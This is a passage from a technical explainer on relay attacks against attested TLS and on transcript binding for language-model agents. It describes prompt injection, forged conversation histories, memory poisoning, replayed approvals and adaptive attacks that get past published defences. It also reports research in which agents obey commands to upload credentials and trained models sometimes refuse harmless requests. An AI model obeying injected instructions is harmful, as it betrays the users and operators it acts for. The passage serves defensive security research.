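| | Value in the evidence | Used by | What an attacker needs |
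|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's random value from TLS | Meta, originally | To forward the ClientHello |
| 2 | A separate random value from the client, the attestation nonce | | To forward the ClientHello |
| 3 | Early exporter | | To forward the ClientHello |
| 4 | Server's public key | | The matching private key |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | | To forward the ClientHello |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, and Meta's updated design | To forward the ClientHello, and the private key |
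| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of the IETF draft | To forward the ClientHello, and the private key |

The client sends both random values in its ClientHello, and the early exporter covers only the ClientHello in these handshakes. An attacker who forwards the ClientHello unchanged to a genuine machine will get evidence that contains the right values. The server's public key is harder to get around, because the attacker must also sign the handshake with the matching private key.

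Sardar and colleagues then defined three levels of binding, each stronger than the one before:

| Level | Secret that the evidence must match | Handshake messages it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffie-Hellman secret | The two public values |
| 2 | Client's handshake traffic key | All of ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | Client's application traffic key | ClientHello to the server's Finished |

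They wrote the property for each level in the same form:

```
for all ev, x, y:
    ClientAccepts(ev, x) and ServerAttests(ev, y)  implies  x = y
```

Here `ev` is the evidence, and `x` and `y` are the secrets that the client and the attested server hold. In the toy Diffie-Hellman exchange, the attacker left Alice with the key 18 and Bob with the key 7. If Alice accepts evidence that Bob made, then `x` = 18 and `y` = 7, and the property fails at level 1.

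Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, reported that none of the candidates reached even level 1 in ProVerif. He added that a binding to the server's public key also requires assuming that the private key doesn't leak. The result therefore means that value 6 depends entirely on that key staying secret, not that value 6 is as weak as value 1.

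Level 2 is not enough for the hospital. The client's handshake traffic key protects only the client's last handshake messages, and both sides derive it before the server authenticates itself. The application traffic key, which belongs to level 3, protects the patient records.

Evidence sent during the handshake can hardly reach level 3, because the application traffic key depends on a transcript that already includes the evidence. The machine's report would have to contain a value that the machine can compute only after finishing the report. Sardar and his co-authors proposed a different binding value and a change to CertificateVerify, which together reach level 2.

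### The relay attack and CVE-2026-33697

The attack on value 6 starts with an attacker who has obtained the genuine machine's private TLS key.

1. The client sends a ClientHello with an attestation nonce. The attacker forwards it to the genuine machine.
2. The machine signs evidence that contains the nonce and its public key, and sends it to the attacker with the rest of its handshake messages.
3. The attacker sends the client his own Diffie-Hellman value with the machine's evidence. He signs this new handshake with the stolen key.
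4. The client finds the right nonce in the evidence, a genuine report and a valid signature under the attested key. It then sends its data to the attacker.

This is the same failure as in the tunnelled logins that Asokan and colleagues studied, because the evidence doesn't depend on the connection's keys.

The people who found the attack reported it in October 2025 to the maker of Cocos AI, a system for running AI on protected machines. The company described the problem in *Cocos AI Attested TLS* in February 2026. In March the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and explains that the evidence covers the temporary TLS key but not the channel.

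Other developers followed during the summer, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*:

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype |
| 23 July | The authors of the original IETF draft withdrew it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems published a warning about relay attacks on its product Contrast |
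| 16 August | Cocos AI published two more warnings, both scored 9.1 |
| 3 and 4 September | Privasys published warnings for five programs and moved two of them to attestation after the handshake |

Sardar and colleagues considered both Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable in September. Meta had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review its design, but the reviewers did not use formal methods and missed the relay attack.

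The higher scores are for other faults, not the relay attack. One of the August warnings from Cocos AI concerns a program that accepted evidence with an empty free field on AMD machines. The binding value is missing, as in the second-to-last row of the test table, and an attacker can exploit this without a stolen key. A warning from Edgeless Systems with a score of at least 9.0 concerns a fault in checking software images. The finders also note that Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, also scored 7.5. But anybody on the internet could use Heartbleed against a vulnerable server, while the relay attack on Cocos AI requires a private key first.

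### Moving attestation after the handshake

The researchers who found this weakness recommend sending the evidence after the handshake, in an exported authenticator. By then both sides can compute an ordinary exporter value, which depends on the same messages as the application traffic key, so the client can reject evidence forwarded from another connection.

This protects the connection even if the server's TLS key leaks, but not if the attestation key does. Sakurai notes that attackers with physical access to some Intel machines can extract the attestation key and then forge reports. The table assumes that the client identifies the server by its evidence alone:

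| Secret the attacker has | Evidence contains a nonce | Evidence contains a nonce and the server's public key | Evidence contains an exporter value, after the handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relay succeeds | Relay fails | Relay fails |
| Server's TLS key | Relay succeeds | Relay succeeds | Relay fails |
| Attestation key | Attacker forges evidence | Attacker forges evidence | Attacker forges evidence |

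The TLS connection works before the client has checked the evidence, so the client must hold back its data until it has done so. Even with an exporter value, the client must check the server's name to prevent diversion.

### How likely is a leaked key?

The finders' own draft contains the sharpest warnings about attestation during the handshake. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and the SEAT working group on attested TLS has not adopted this one. Sardar is also an author of the draft for attestation after the handshake. Neither fact makes the ProVerif results wrong, but the case for abandoning attestation during the handshake depends on how likely the server's key is to leak.

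In July 2025, Eric Rescorla (Ekr, 2025) explained on the TLS mailing list why a key might be enough. If the evidence attests to a key, and that key signs the handshake transcript, then the evidence indirectly covers the connection. He said he hadn't studied the attestation format closely. His argument is sound as long as only the attested machine can use the key.

Sakurai makes that assumption explicit. His analysis excludes software bugs in the protected environment, so in it a key can leak only through a physical attack on the machine. As a remedy, he proposes a certificate from the machine's operator showing that the machine is in a guarded building. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* also describes the attack as requiring physical access or an advanced attack on the processor.

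Sardar and colleagues reply that keys leak in other ways. Somebody may supply the key from outside when the program starts, or copy a virtual machine together with the state of its random number generator. They also cite a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. The flaw shows that an attestation report can be valid even though the key it covers is weak, but they don't show that it exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

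Other designers have tried to keep attestation in the handshake without depending on the key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system in which the evidence covers the server's Diffie-Hellman value. The client holds back its Finished message and all data until the evidence passes. A stolen signing key should not be enough to defeat this design, because the attacker would also need evidence for a Diffie-Hellman value whose secret he knows. Reddy (2026) announced a separate draft that ties the evidence more closely to the private key. This makes it harder to substitute another key, but it doesn't help if an attacker has a copy of the private key.

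Speed is the main argument for keeping attestation in the handshake. Attesting afterwards takes an extra exchange of messages, and in 2024 Sardar himself recommended the in-handshake design for that reason. The finders now answer that many connections stay open for a long time and need fresh evidence more than once. Those connections need a way to attest after the handshake anyway, so a second method inside it only adds complexity. Their argument is weaker for short connections, where the client asks for evidence once and any delay matters.

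The successor to the withdrawn draft combines both approaches. It attests during the handshake with a new binding value and can repeat the check later. Sardar and colleagues say the new value still contains no secret shared by the two ends, so it doesn't stop a relay. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter, so ProVerif results should matter there. In July 2026 the choice of approach was still open, and a further draft, *Intra-vs-post* (2026), was collecting members' opinions on it.

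## Signing instructions and conversation history for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering email or paying invoices. The model only reads and writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, and the program around it runs the requested function and returns the result as more text. At each step, the program also combines messages from several senders into the text the model reads. A genuine message can end up in the wrong place in that text, just as a login proof can end up on the wrong connection.

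### How an agent's input is put together

For each call to the model, the program joins these parts into one text:

| Part | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, with the rules for the task | The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent |
| Tool definitions | The operator or the tool's supplier |
| Requests | The user |
| Earlier replies and tool calls | The model |
| Tool results | Anyone whose email, web page or file the tool fetched |
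| Messages from other agents | Those agents, which may belong to other companies |
| Memory | The program, from notes it saved in earlier sessions |

Markers separate the parts of the text a language model reads, and training teaches the model to treat them differently. But the model has no separate input for commands, so text in any part can influence what it does next. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction from a source that has no authority to give one.

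Many model providers keep no record of a conversation between calls. The program calling the model therefore sends the entire history each time, including the model's earlier replies, and the model relies on that copy.

The concepts from secure connections carry over as follows:

| Concept | In a login over TLS | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | User or server | Operator, user, tool supplier or another agent |
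| Session | One connection | One task or conversation |
| Transcript | The handshake messages | The system prompt, tool definitions, messages and tool results, in order |
| Intended recipient | The server's name | A particular agent or tool |
| Who checks the proof | The software at each end | The program around the model |

The last row matters because a language model can't reliably verify a signature. Ordinary code has to verify it before the text reaches the model, or before a tool runs.

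### Messages in the wrong place

The simplest splice is a forged conversation history. In March 2025 Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft showed that a caller could insert an invented reply in which the model appeared to have already agreed to a forbidden request. Many models then continued as if they had written the reply themselves. Russinovich and Salem suggested that providers store the history themselves or sign it.

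When an agent has memory, a false message from one session can affect later ones. In 2025 Atharv Singh Patlan and colleagues planted false records in the memory of ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. The agent shared its memory between chat platforms, so a record planted through one platform could redirect a payment requested through another. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" links that told assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources. An assistant that obeys may later treat a company's claim as the user's own preference.

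An attacker can also replay a genuine message in a different session. The best-documented case involves models' hidden reasoning, which providers send to callers in encrypted form.

Finally, a program may attribute a message to the wrong sender. In January 2026 the security firm AppOmni described such a flaw in workplace software from ServiceNow, which had already fixed it. The software authenticated messages from outside chat services with one secret shared by all customers, and identified users by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an employee's address could impersonate that employee and give instructions to their employer's agents. Agents that all share a key can also impersonate one another, as can devices that share a pre-shared key in TLS.

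### One approval in two sessions

Suppose Alice supervises an agent that cleans up a company's database. On Monday the agent asks whether to delete 40 test accounts. Alice replies "Yes, go ahead", and her device signs those words.

In a new session on Tuesday, the agent requests approval to delete 9,000 customer accounts. An attacker who has a copy of Monday's signed reply and can write to Tuesday's log inserts the reply there. The program around the model checks the signature with Alice's public key, finds it valid and reports to the model that she has approved the deletion.

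To prevent this, Alice's device can sign the reply together with its context:

```
entry     = Encode(purpose, sender, session, sequence number,
                   recipient, previous hash, text)
signature = Sign(alice_key, entry)
next hash = Hash(Encode(entry, signature))
```

Encode writes each field with its length. The purpose is a fixed label that keeps other software from accepting the signature for something else. The previous hash covers the log up to the agent's question, and the next entry will include the hash of this one. When the attacker tries again, the program compares these values:

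| Field | Monday's reply | What the program expects on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Session | M-71 | T-94 |
| Sequence number | 6 | 12 |
| Recipient | Clean-up agent | Clean-up agent |
| Previous hash | a91c… | 07be… |

The program rejects the reply because three fields differ. If the attacker changes them to the expected values, the signature no longer verifies.

The fields also stop attacks within a single session. The sequence number prevents anyone from using the approval twice, and the recipient field prevents another agent from acting on it. The words "Yes, go ahead" don't identify the question Alice saw, so the previous hash ties her answer to it.

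This works only if Alice's device computes the previous hash from the messages it displayed to her. If the device accepts the hash from the agent's program, an attacker who controls that program can show her one question and have her sign her answer as a reply to a different one. The OAuth clients in the audience injection attack made a similar mistake when they took the recipient's name from the attacker.

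### What three proposals sign

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposed wrapping each part of the input in a signed "fence":

```
signature = Sign(key, SHA-256(content || metadata))
```

The metadata must include a type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted), and can also include the source and the time. A gateway checks every fence before the text reaches the model, and rejects the whole input if any fence fails.

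In this design, the application signs the text no matter who wrote it. For example, a stranger's restaurant review gets a valid signature with the rating "untrusted". The signature therefore proves how the application classified the text and that nobody has changed it since.

None of a fence's standard fields identifies the session, the position in the input or the recipient. In Peh's design, the gateway checks each fence independently and doesn't reject old ones. Peh also recommends signing stored content once and reusing it. Peh doesn't discuss replay, but it follows from the design that a fence with trusted instructions would also pass in another input whose gateway accepts the same key. An attacker who can edit the assembled input could remove a fence, such as one containing a spending limit, and the others would still verify. This resembles the Terrapin attack on SSH, in which the attacker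 deleted a message without knowing any key.

Implementers can add their own fields, which the signature would cover. A session field would require signing the operator's rules again for each session, but this would take little time, since Peh's laptop produced two fences in 1.3 milliseconds. Peh reports that fencing stopped every injection in his experiment, but he tested only two kinds of attack, neither of which moved a valid fence.

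Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, bind each instruction to the one it came from. A user may ask an agent to analyse quarterly sales, and the agent may then write its own instruction to search a report for revenue. They call each of these an authenticated prompt, and the agent signs it as follows:

```
signature = Sign(agent_key, Hash(text || id || parent || policy || metadata))
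```

The second prompt carries the identifier, text and signature of both its parent (the instruction it came from) and the root (the user's original request). A checker can therefore compare the latest step with the original request, however many steps lie between them. The policy lists what the prompt may do, and each new prompt can only keep or reduce its parent's permissions.

The second part of the design, authenticated context, protects the agent's history and working data. Each context belongs to one principal and has a sequence number that rises with every tool call. The agent's signed request must contain the current number. After the call, the program extends a hash chain:

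```
H[n+1] = SHA-256(H[n] || signature on the request || result)
```

Changing an earlier result changes every later hash, but an attacker who can rewrite the entire log can recompute those hashes. The program must therefore also verify the signatures in the log and keep the latest hash where the attacker can't replace it.

This proposal comes closest to Alice's second signature, but its description is incomplete. A diagram of the replay defence shows the context's identifier inside the prompt's signature, but the formula doesn't list it, though it may be part of the metadata. A request's signature probably covers the recipient, since the request names the tool that should receive it, but Rajagopalan and Rao don't list the signed fields. Their pseudocode for checking a request verifies the signature and the permissions but not the sequence number, so an implementation that followed only the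 pseudocode would accept a replay.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their design detected every attack in six categories, including replay, with no false alarms. They did the evaluation themselves, and the design is built on the platform of MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works. They describe representative attacks but don't say how many they ran, and they put off publishing the full details until after acceptance.

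In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) set out a broader security framework for agents, which they hope will become an industry standard. One part computes an integrity hash from each message's origin, content and metadata, and adds it to the tags around the message. The program can reject a message whose hash doesn't match.

Neelou and colleagues compare this to signing requests with a MAC, but they specify neither an algorithm nor a key. Without a key, an attacker who changes a message can compute a new hash for it. They also don't specify whether the metadata includes a session, position or recipient. The hashes in their examples are only 32 bits long, but they seem to be placeholders, since two different tool results have the same hash. If a real system used an unkeyed hash that short, an attacker could find another text with a given hash in about four billion attempts, which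 is little work for one computer. Neelou and colleagues published no measurements of how well the framework stops attacks.

| Design | Session | Position | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Fencing | No standard field | No standard field | No standard field |
| Authenticated prompts | In a diagram, but not in the formula | Parent's signature | Probably, for requests to tools |
| Authenticated context | Context identifier | Sequence number and hash chain | Probably, for requests to tools |
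| A2AS integrity hash | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Alice's second signature | Yes | Sequence number and previous hash | Yes |

The formulas of Peh and of Rajagopalan and Rao also join fields without recording their lengths. TLS includes the length of each message in its transcript hash to fix the boundaries between messages. Whether an attacker could exploit the missing lengths depends on which values the software accepts in each field.

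### Signed reasoning blocks

Model providers already use transcript binding for a narrower purpose. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers hide the raw text, but a service that keeps no record between calls has to send the caller an encrypted copy, which the caller returns with the next request.

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the signature on these blocks as proof that Claude had generated them. Such a signature does not show which conversation a block came from. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that Anthropic and OpenAI both rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in other sessions, and even in other accounts. Green could do little harm with this himself, and Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications. In an August update, he wrote that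 a group of European researchers had since turned the idea into a working attack.

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began checking each reasoning block against the conversation that produced it, including the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. Each block also records the previous one, so the blocks form their own chain. If anything has changed, the service rejects the request unless the caller has asked it to drop the affected blocks and continue.

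| Change since the block was made | Result |
|---|---|
| New messages at the end | Valid |
| An edit to an earlier message, the system prompt or a tool | Invalid |
| Removal of the oldest reasoning blocks | Valid |
| Removal of a reasoning block from the middle | Every later block is invalid |
| A new web address for an image with the same contents | Valid |
| The same address, now returning a different image | Invalid |

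Legitimate programs break this rule easily. Some put the current time into the system prompt at every request, which invalidates all the earlier blocks. Others shorten a long conversation by summarising its oldest part. Anthropic now lets programs append new rules instead of editing old ones. It can also shorten conversations on its own servers, which doesn't count as an edit.

Anthropic made the change mainly to prevent distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's output without permission. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Several models also restrict a block to the account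 that created it and accounts linked to it. If another account submits the block, the service drops it without an error.

The check protects only the reasoning blocks. A program can remove them all, replace the conversation with a summary and continue, which Anthropic recommends as a simple way to shorten a conversation. The check therefore doesn't detect an invented reply in a history without reasoning blocks. Anthropic also doesn't list a session identifier among the things the check compares, so a block would presumably also pass in another conversation on the same account that begins identically.

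According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a program that uses Gemini 3 must return the signature that came with the first tool call of each step in the current turn. The service doesn't check signatures from earlier turns. If the model makes several tool calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google also publishes placeholder values that turn the check off, for histories that come from another model. It presents the signatures as a way to preserve the quality of the model's reasoning, not as a security measure. Because of these gaps, a designer can't rely on the signatures to prove that a history is genuine.

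### Sessions, tokens and agent cards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. Since its June 2025 version, the specification has bound each access token to the server it is meant for. The client must name that server when it requests a token. The server must reject tokens issued for another recipient, and it must not pass a client's token on to another service. The specification doesn't require proof of possession, such as DPoP, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was issued for.

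An MCP server can also assign an identifier to each session, but it must not treat the identifier as proof of who is calling. MCP's security guidance describes an attack in which someone learns a user's session identifier and submits a message under it, which the server then delivers to the user's agent as a tool result. The guidance calls for unpredictable identifiers, stored together with the user's identity. In 2025 the security firm JFrog found an MCP library that used memory addresses as session identifiers. Because programs reuse memory, an attacker could collect identifiers that the library would later assign to other users.

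Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a card with its name, address, skills and login methods, and its operator can choose to sign the card. The signature covers only the card, not the messages agents exchange or the task and conversation identifiers in them. Agents rely on TLS and an ordinary login to secure those messages.

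A signed card resembles an end-point binding value because it identifies an agent and stays the same across sessions. The card may specify where to find the key that verifies it. A client that trusts any key it finds there would accept a card that an attacker wrote and signed with his own key, so the client needs a separate reason to trust the key, such as a list of approved suppliers.

### A log for more than two parties

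A single task may involve a user, several agents and a set of tools. If one program passes messages between them, it can show different histories to different participants. The group could then disagree about what happened even if each pair had a secure connection and a matching transcript.

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), the IETF's 2023 standard for encrypted group chats, also known as RFC 9420, solves this problem for changes to a group. A change, such as adding a member, takes effect through a message called a Commit, which begins a new epoch. Every member keeps a running hash:

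```
confirmed[n] = Hash(interim[n-1] || Commit[n] and its signature)
tag[n]       = MAC(confirmation_key[n], confirmed[n])
interim[n]   = Hash(confirmed[n] || tag[n])
```

The Commit's sender computes the tag from the new confirmed hash, so that hash can't include the tag. The interim hash adds the tag afterwards, for use in the next epoch. The group's keys also depend on the confirmed hash. If a dishonest server sends two members different Commits, their hashes and keys differ from then on, and neither accepts the other's later messages.

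When a member of an MLS group signs a message, the signature also covers the group's identifier, the epoch and the confirmed hash. A message signed in one group therefore fails verification in another. But the confirmed hash includes only Commits, not the chat messages between them. If Alice sent "Yes, go ahead" in an MLS chat, her signature would cover the group and the epoch but not the question she was answering. A log for agents should therefore hash every instruction, reply and tool result.

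The participants also have to agree on the order of entries. MLS allows one Commit per epoch, so if two members send one at the same time, the group must choose between them. Agents often run several tools at once, and the results may arrive in any order, so the program has to choose one order and send it to everyone before anybody signs the next entry. When a long log is shortened to a summary, whoever writes the summary should sign it as a new entry that includes the hash of the old log, so that the participants can check what it replaced.

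### What a valid signature leaves open

With all of this in place, a program can verify who sent each message, to whom, in which session and at which point, but not whether the agent should obey it. A supplier may sign an invoice and send it to the right agent without noticing that someone has hidden an instruction in the attached file. Peh acknowledges that fences authenticate text but don't control how a model interprets it.

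The agent's own signature has the same limit. Suppose the agent reads the invoice, follows the hidden instruction and requests a payment to the attacker. The program signs the request with the agent's key and includes the correct session, sequence number, recipient and previous hash. Every check passes, because the request did come from this agent at this point in the session. Rajagopalan and Rao's design can block the payment if it exceeds the permissions attached to the user's request, but they don't claim that it stops an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

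Channel binding detected the attack in the café because the attacker had to move the login code to another connection. The hidden instruction reaches the agent through the proper channel, in a file that the user asked it to read, so channel binding would not detect it.

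## Whether a model heeds a verified source label

Even if the program around an agent correctly labels the supplier's invoice "untrusted", the model may still follow the instruction hidden in the file.

When a server requires channel binding, it compares two values and rejects the login if they differ. A language model doesn't run this kind of check on a source label. It uses the label and the file together to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is, so the label can make a payment to the attacker less likely but can't rule one out. The protection it gives depends on how strongly it influences the model and whether an attacker can overcome that influence.

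### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

The markers that separate the parts of a model's input are called role tags. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's rules. They worked at OpenAI and proposed training models to respect this order:

| Message | Privilege |
|---|---|
| System message from the operator | Highest |
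| User's message | Medium |
| Model's own earlier output | Lower |
| Tool result, such as a web page | Lowest |

A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be of little use. An operator's car sales assistant should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but it should refuse if the user asks it to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues therefore made two sets of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would if given the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

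They treated every instruction in a tool result as one to ignore. To produce examples, they trained another model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it when the insertions misled the original model.

The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at keeping its system message secret. It was also over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks (user attempts to get around a model's safety rules), although its training data contained none. But it sometimes refused harmless requests.

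Providers now deliberately train models to follow the ranking, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). Ordinary training data has the same effect, because in recorded conversations the assistant almost always obeys the system message. Correct labelling is therefore a security requirement, because if the program mistakenly puts a stranger's text under a privileged tag, that text will have more influence on the model.

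In March 2026, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* introduced a newer set of training tasks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) explains that a program can check the answers to these tasks and that the training produces new attacks as it runs. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that following the hierarchy is difficult to train, partly because a model can learn to refuse too much instead of learning which instructions take priority.

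### What role probes found inside the model

A model can give the right answer without relying on the tags, for example by recognising a familiar attack. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether the tags determine how the model represents a passage internally. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property of the token from those numbers, in this case its role.

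Training such a probe on real conversations would be misleading. Users' messages have user tags and also sound like users, so the probe might learn the style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical under all five, so the probe could learn only what the tags changed. For a token t with internal numbers h_t, they defined:

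```
Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)
```

They defined similar scores for the other roles. For instance, "CoTness" is the probability that a token belongs to the model's reasoning, or chain of thought.

They first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. They left the words alone and changed only the tags:

| Tags on the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
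|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With user tags around everything, the reasoning had an average Userness of only 2%. Its style had outweighed the tag.

Ye and colleagues then tested users' messages from 200 real conversations on four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They put the messages under tool tags, where an agent would find a command hidden in a web page. Average Userness was still between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%.

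In gpt-oss-20b, how strongly text scored as "system" depended mainly on its position in the input. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100%, while a correctly tagged system message starting at token 100 scored about 5%. An operator who inserts a rule late in a conversation therefore can't assume that the system tag gives the rule full authority.

### From confusion to attack success

To test whether these scores predict behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of credentials to an outside server. The command was always the same, but it appeared in 212 settings, many of which named a source for it. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts and measured the command's Userness before the agent responded. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

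This experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, which had obeyed 26% of ordinary injected commands in an earlier test with a similar task. The other models in that test obeyed no more than 2%. The 70% figure therefore shows how much risk can vary within one fairly vulnerable model, not how often attacks work on agents in general. But when the web page in the earlier test also contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning, between 56% and 70% of attacks succeeded on every model, including those that had rarely obeyed ordinary commands.

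The 1,000 attempts mostly varied the stated source of the command, not its style. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the stated source. Its coefficient in their regression is 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601). This doesn't prove that Userness caused the difference, because the settings may also have affected the agent in other ways.

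A separate experiment gives better evidence that style matters. Ye and colleagues rephrased the text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

They conclude that current models resist injections mostly by memorising attack patterns. They also argue against relying on more training of this kind, because a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspect will also treat a genuine one from its user that way. The probes covered only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may represent roles differently.

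### An experiment in which labels stopped every attack

Peh's experiment with Prompt Fencing, by contrast, seems to show that models do heed source labels. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate restaurant reviews, and added a command to half of the reviews, such as one to return a rating of 100. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded (141 of 150 on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini). With signed fences, none of the 300 succeeded.

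If the attempts were independent, no successes in 300 would put the true success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to similar attacks on the same task. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the fences, because Peh added rules to the fenced prompts telling the model never to treat untrusted text as instructions, and he didn't test those rules without the fences. The model couldn't check signatures, so unsigned labels might have worked just as well against these attacks. In a separate test, the signatures allowed the gateway to reject a forged fence before it reached the model.

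| | Peh's experiment | Ye and colleagues' 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-20b |
| Task | Rate a review | Summarise a web page, with access to files and commands |
| Label | Fence, with rules explaining it | Ordinary tool tag |
| Attack | Command to change the rating | Command to upload a file, in 212 settings |
| Success | 0% with fences | 2% to 70%, depending on Userness |

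Both results can be correct, because Ye and colleagues measured how a model represents a command, while Peh measured only whether the rating changed. A model may represent a command as coming from the user and still refuse it because it detects the attack or another rule forbids the command.

The review task is also easier to protect, because rating a review doesn't require following any instructions inside it, so a model can safely ignore them all. An agent, however, has to use what it reads to decide what to do next. For example, if a user asks it to pay an invoice, it must take the amount and the account number from a file that someone else wrote.

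Neither provider had trained its model to recognise fences. The protection came from rules in the prompt, which the model weighs against everything else it reads. Peh calls this approach a simulation and expects that reliable enforcement will require models trained for it. His attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise an attack that fails.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

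In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used programs that try an attack, score the result and revise the text, and they chose a method to suit each defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

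Of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, Spotlighting was the most like Prompt Fencing. It marks trusted text with delimiters and tells the model to pay particular attention to it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. The researchers' automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human participants found 265 successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues didn't test Prompt Fencing, but an attacker could leave its fences intact and search for wording that the model follows even inside an untrusted fence.

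On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search broke 69% of the cases, while the human participants together broke all of them. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore fail against human attackers.

For these results, Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with ample computing power and, in many tests, feedback from the defended system. Someone who sends a single email to an unfamiliar agent would find it harder to succeed, though an attacker who can get the same product could practise on it first. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) limits the attacker to ten rounds of queries to the defended agent. It also tests attack pages already optimised against a different agent. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates aren't comparable across defences, because each test followed that defence's original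 evaluation.

### Delimiters that outsiders can't write

Attackers can imitate a label made of ordinary text. StruQ, a defence from 2024, prevents this by reserving special tokens to separate instructions from data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a filter removes these tokens from incoming text, so an outsider can't write a valid delimiter. The developers then train the model, using examples with and without injected commands, to follow only the instructions outside the data section.

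If the filter works, the program's delimiters are as hard for an outsider to forge as a signed fence. StruQ stopped nearly all the known handwritten attacks. But attacks succeeded in about 60% of cases when they used GCG, a method that uses the model's weights to search for a short string that makes the attacker's desired answer more likely. These attacks don't need to forge a delimiter because they change how the model responds to the text inside the correct delimiters.

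*SecAlign* (2024) kept the separation but changed the training. For each injected command, the model sees one answer that ignores the command and one that follows it, and learns to prefer the first. *SecAlign* reported that this cut the success rate of optimised attacks to less than a quarter of their rate against StruQ. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the original tests of both defences mainly used one injected command, which told the model to print a particular phrase. It found that both defences were less effective against a version of GCG adapted to them.

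Nasr and colleagues also tested StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. Their attack on StruQ worked in every case they tried. Against the newer SecAlign, 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones. Most of these adaptive attacks imitated a system message in ordinary words, without the reserved tokens. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that wording can outweigh a tag.

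### Putting the source into the model's numbers

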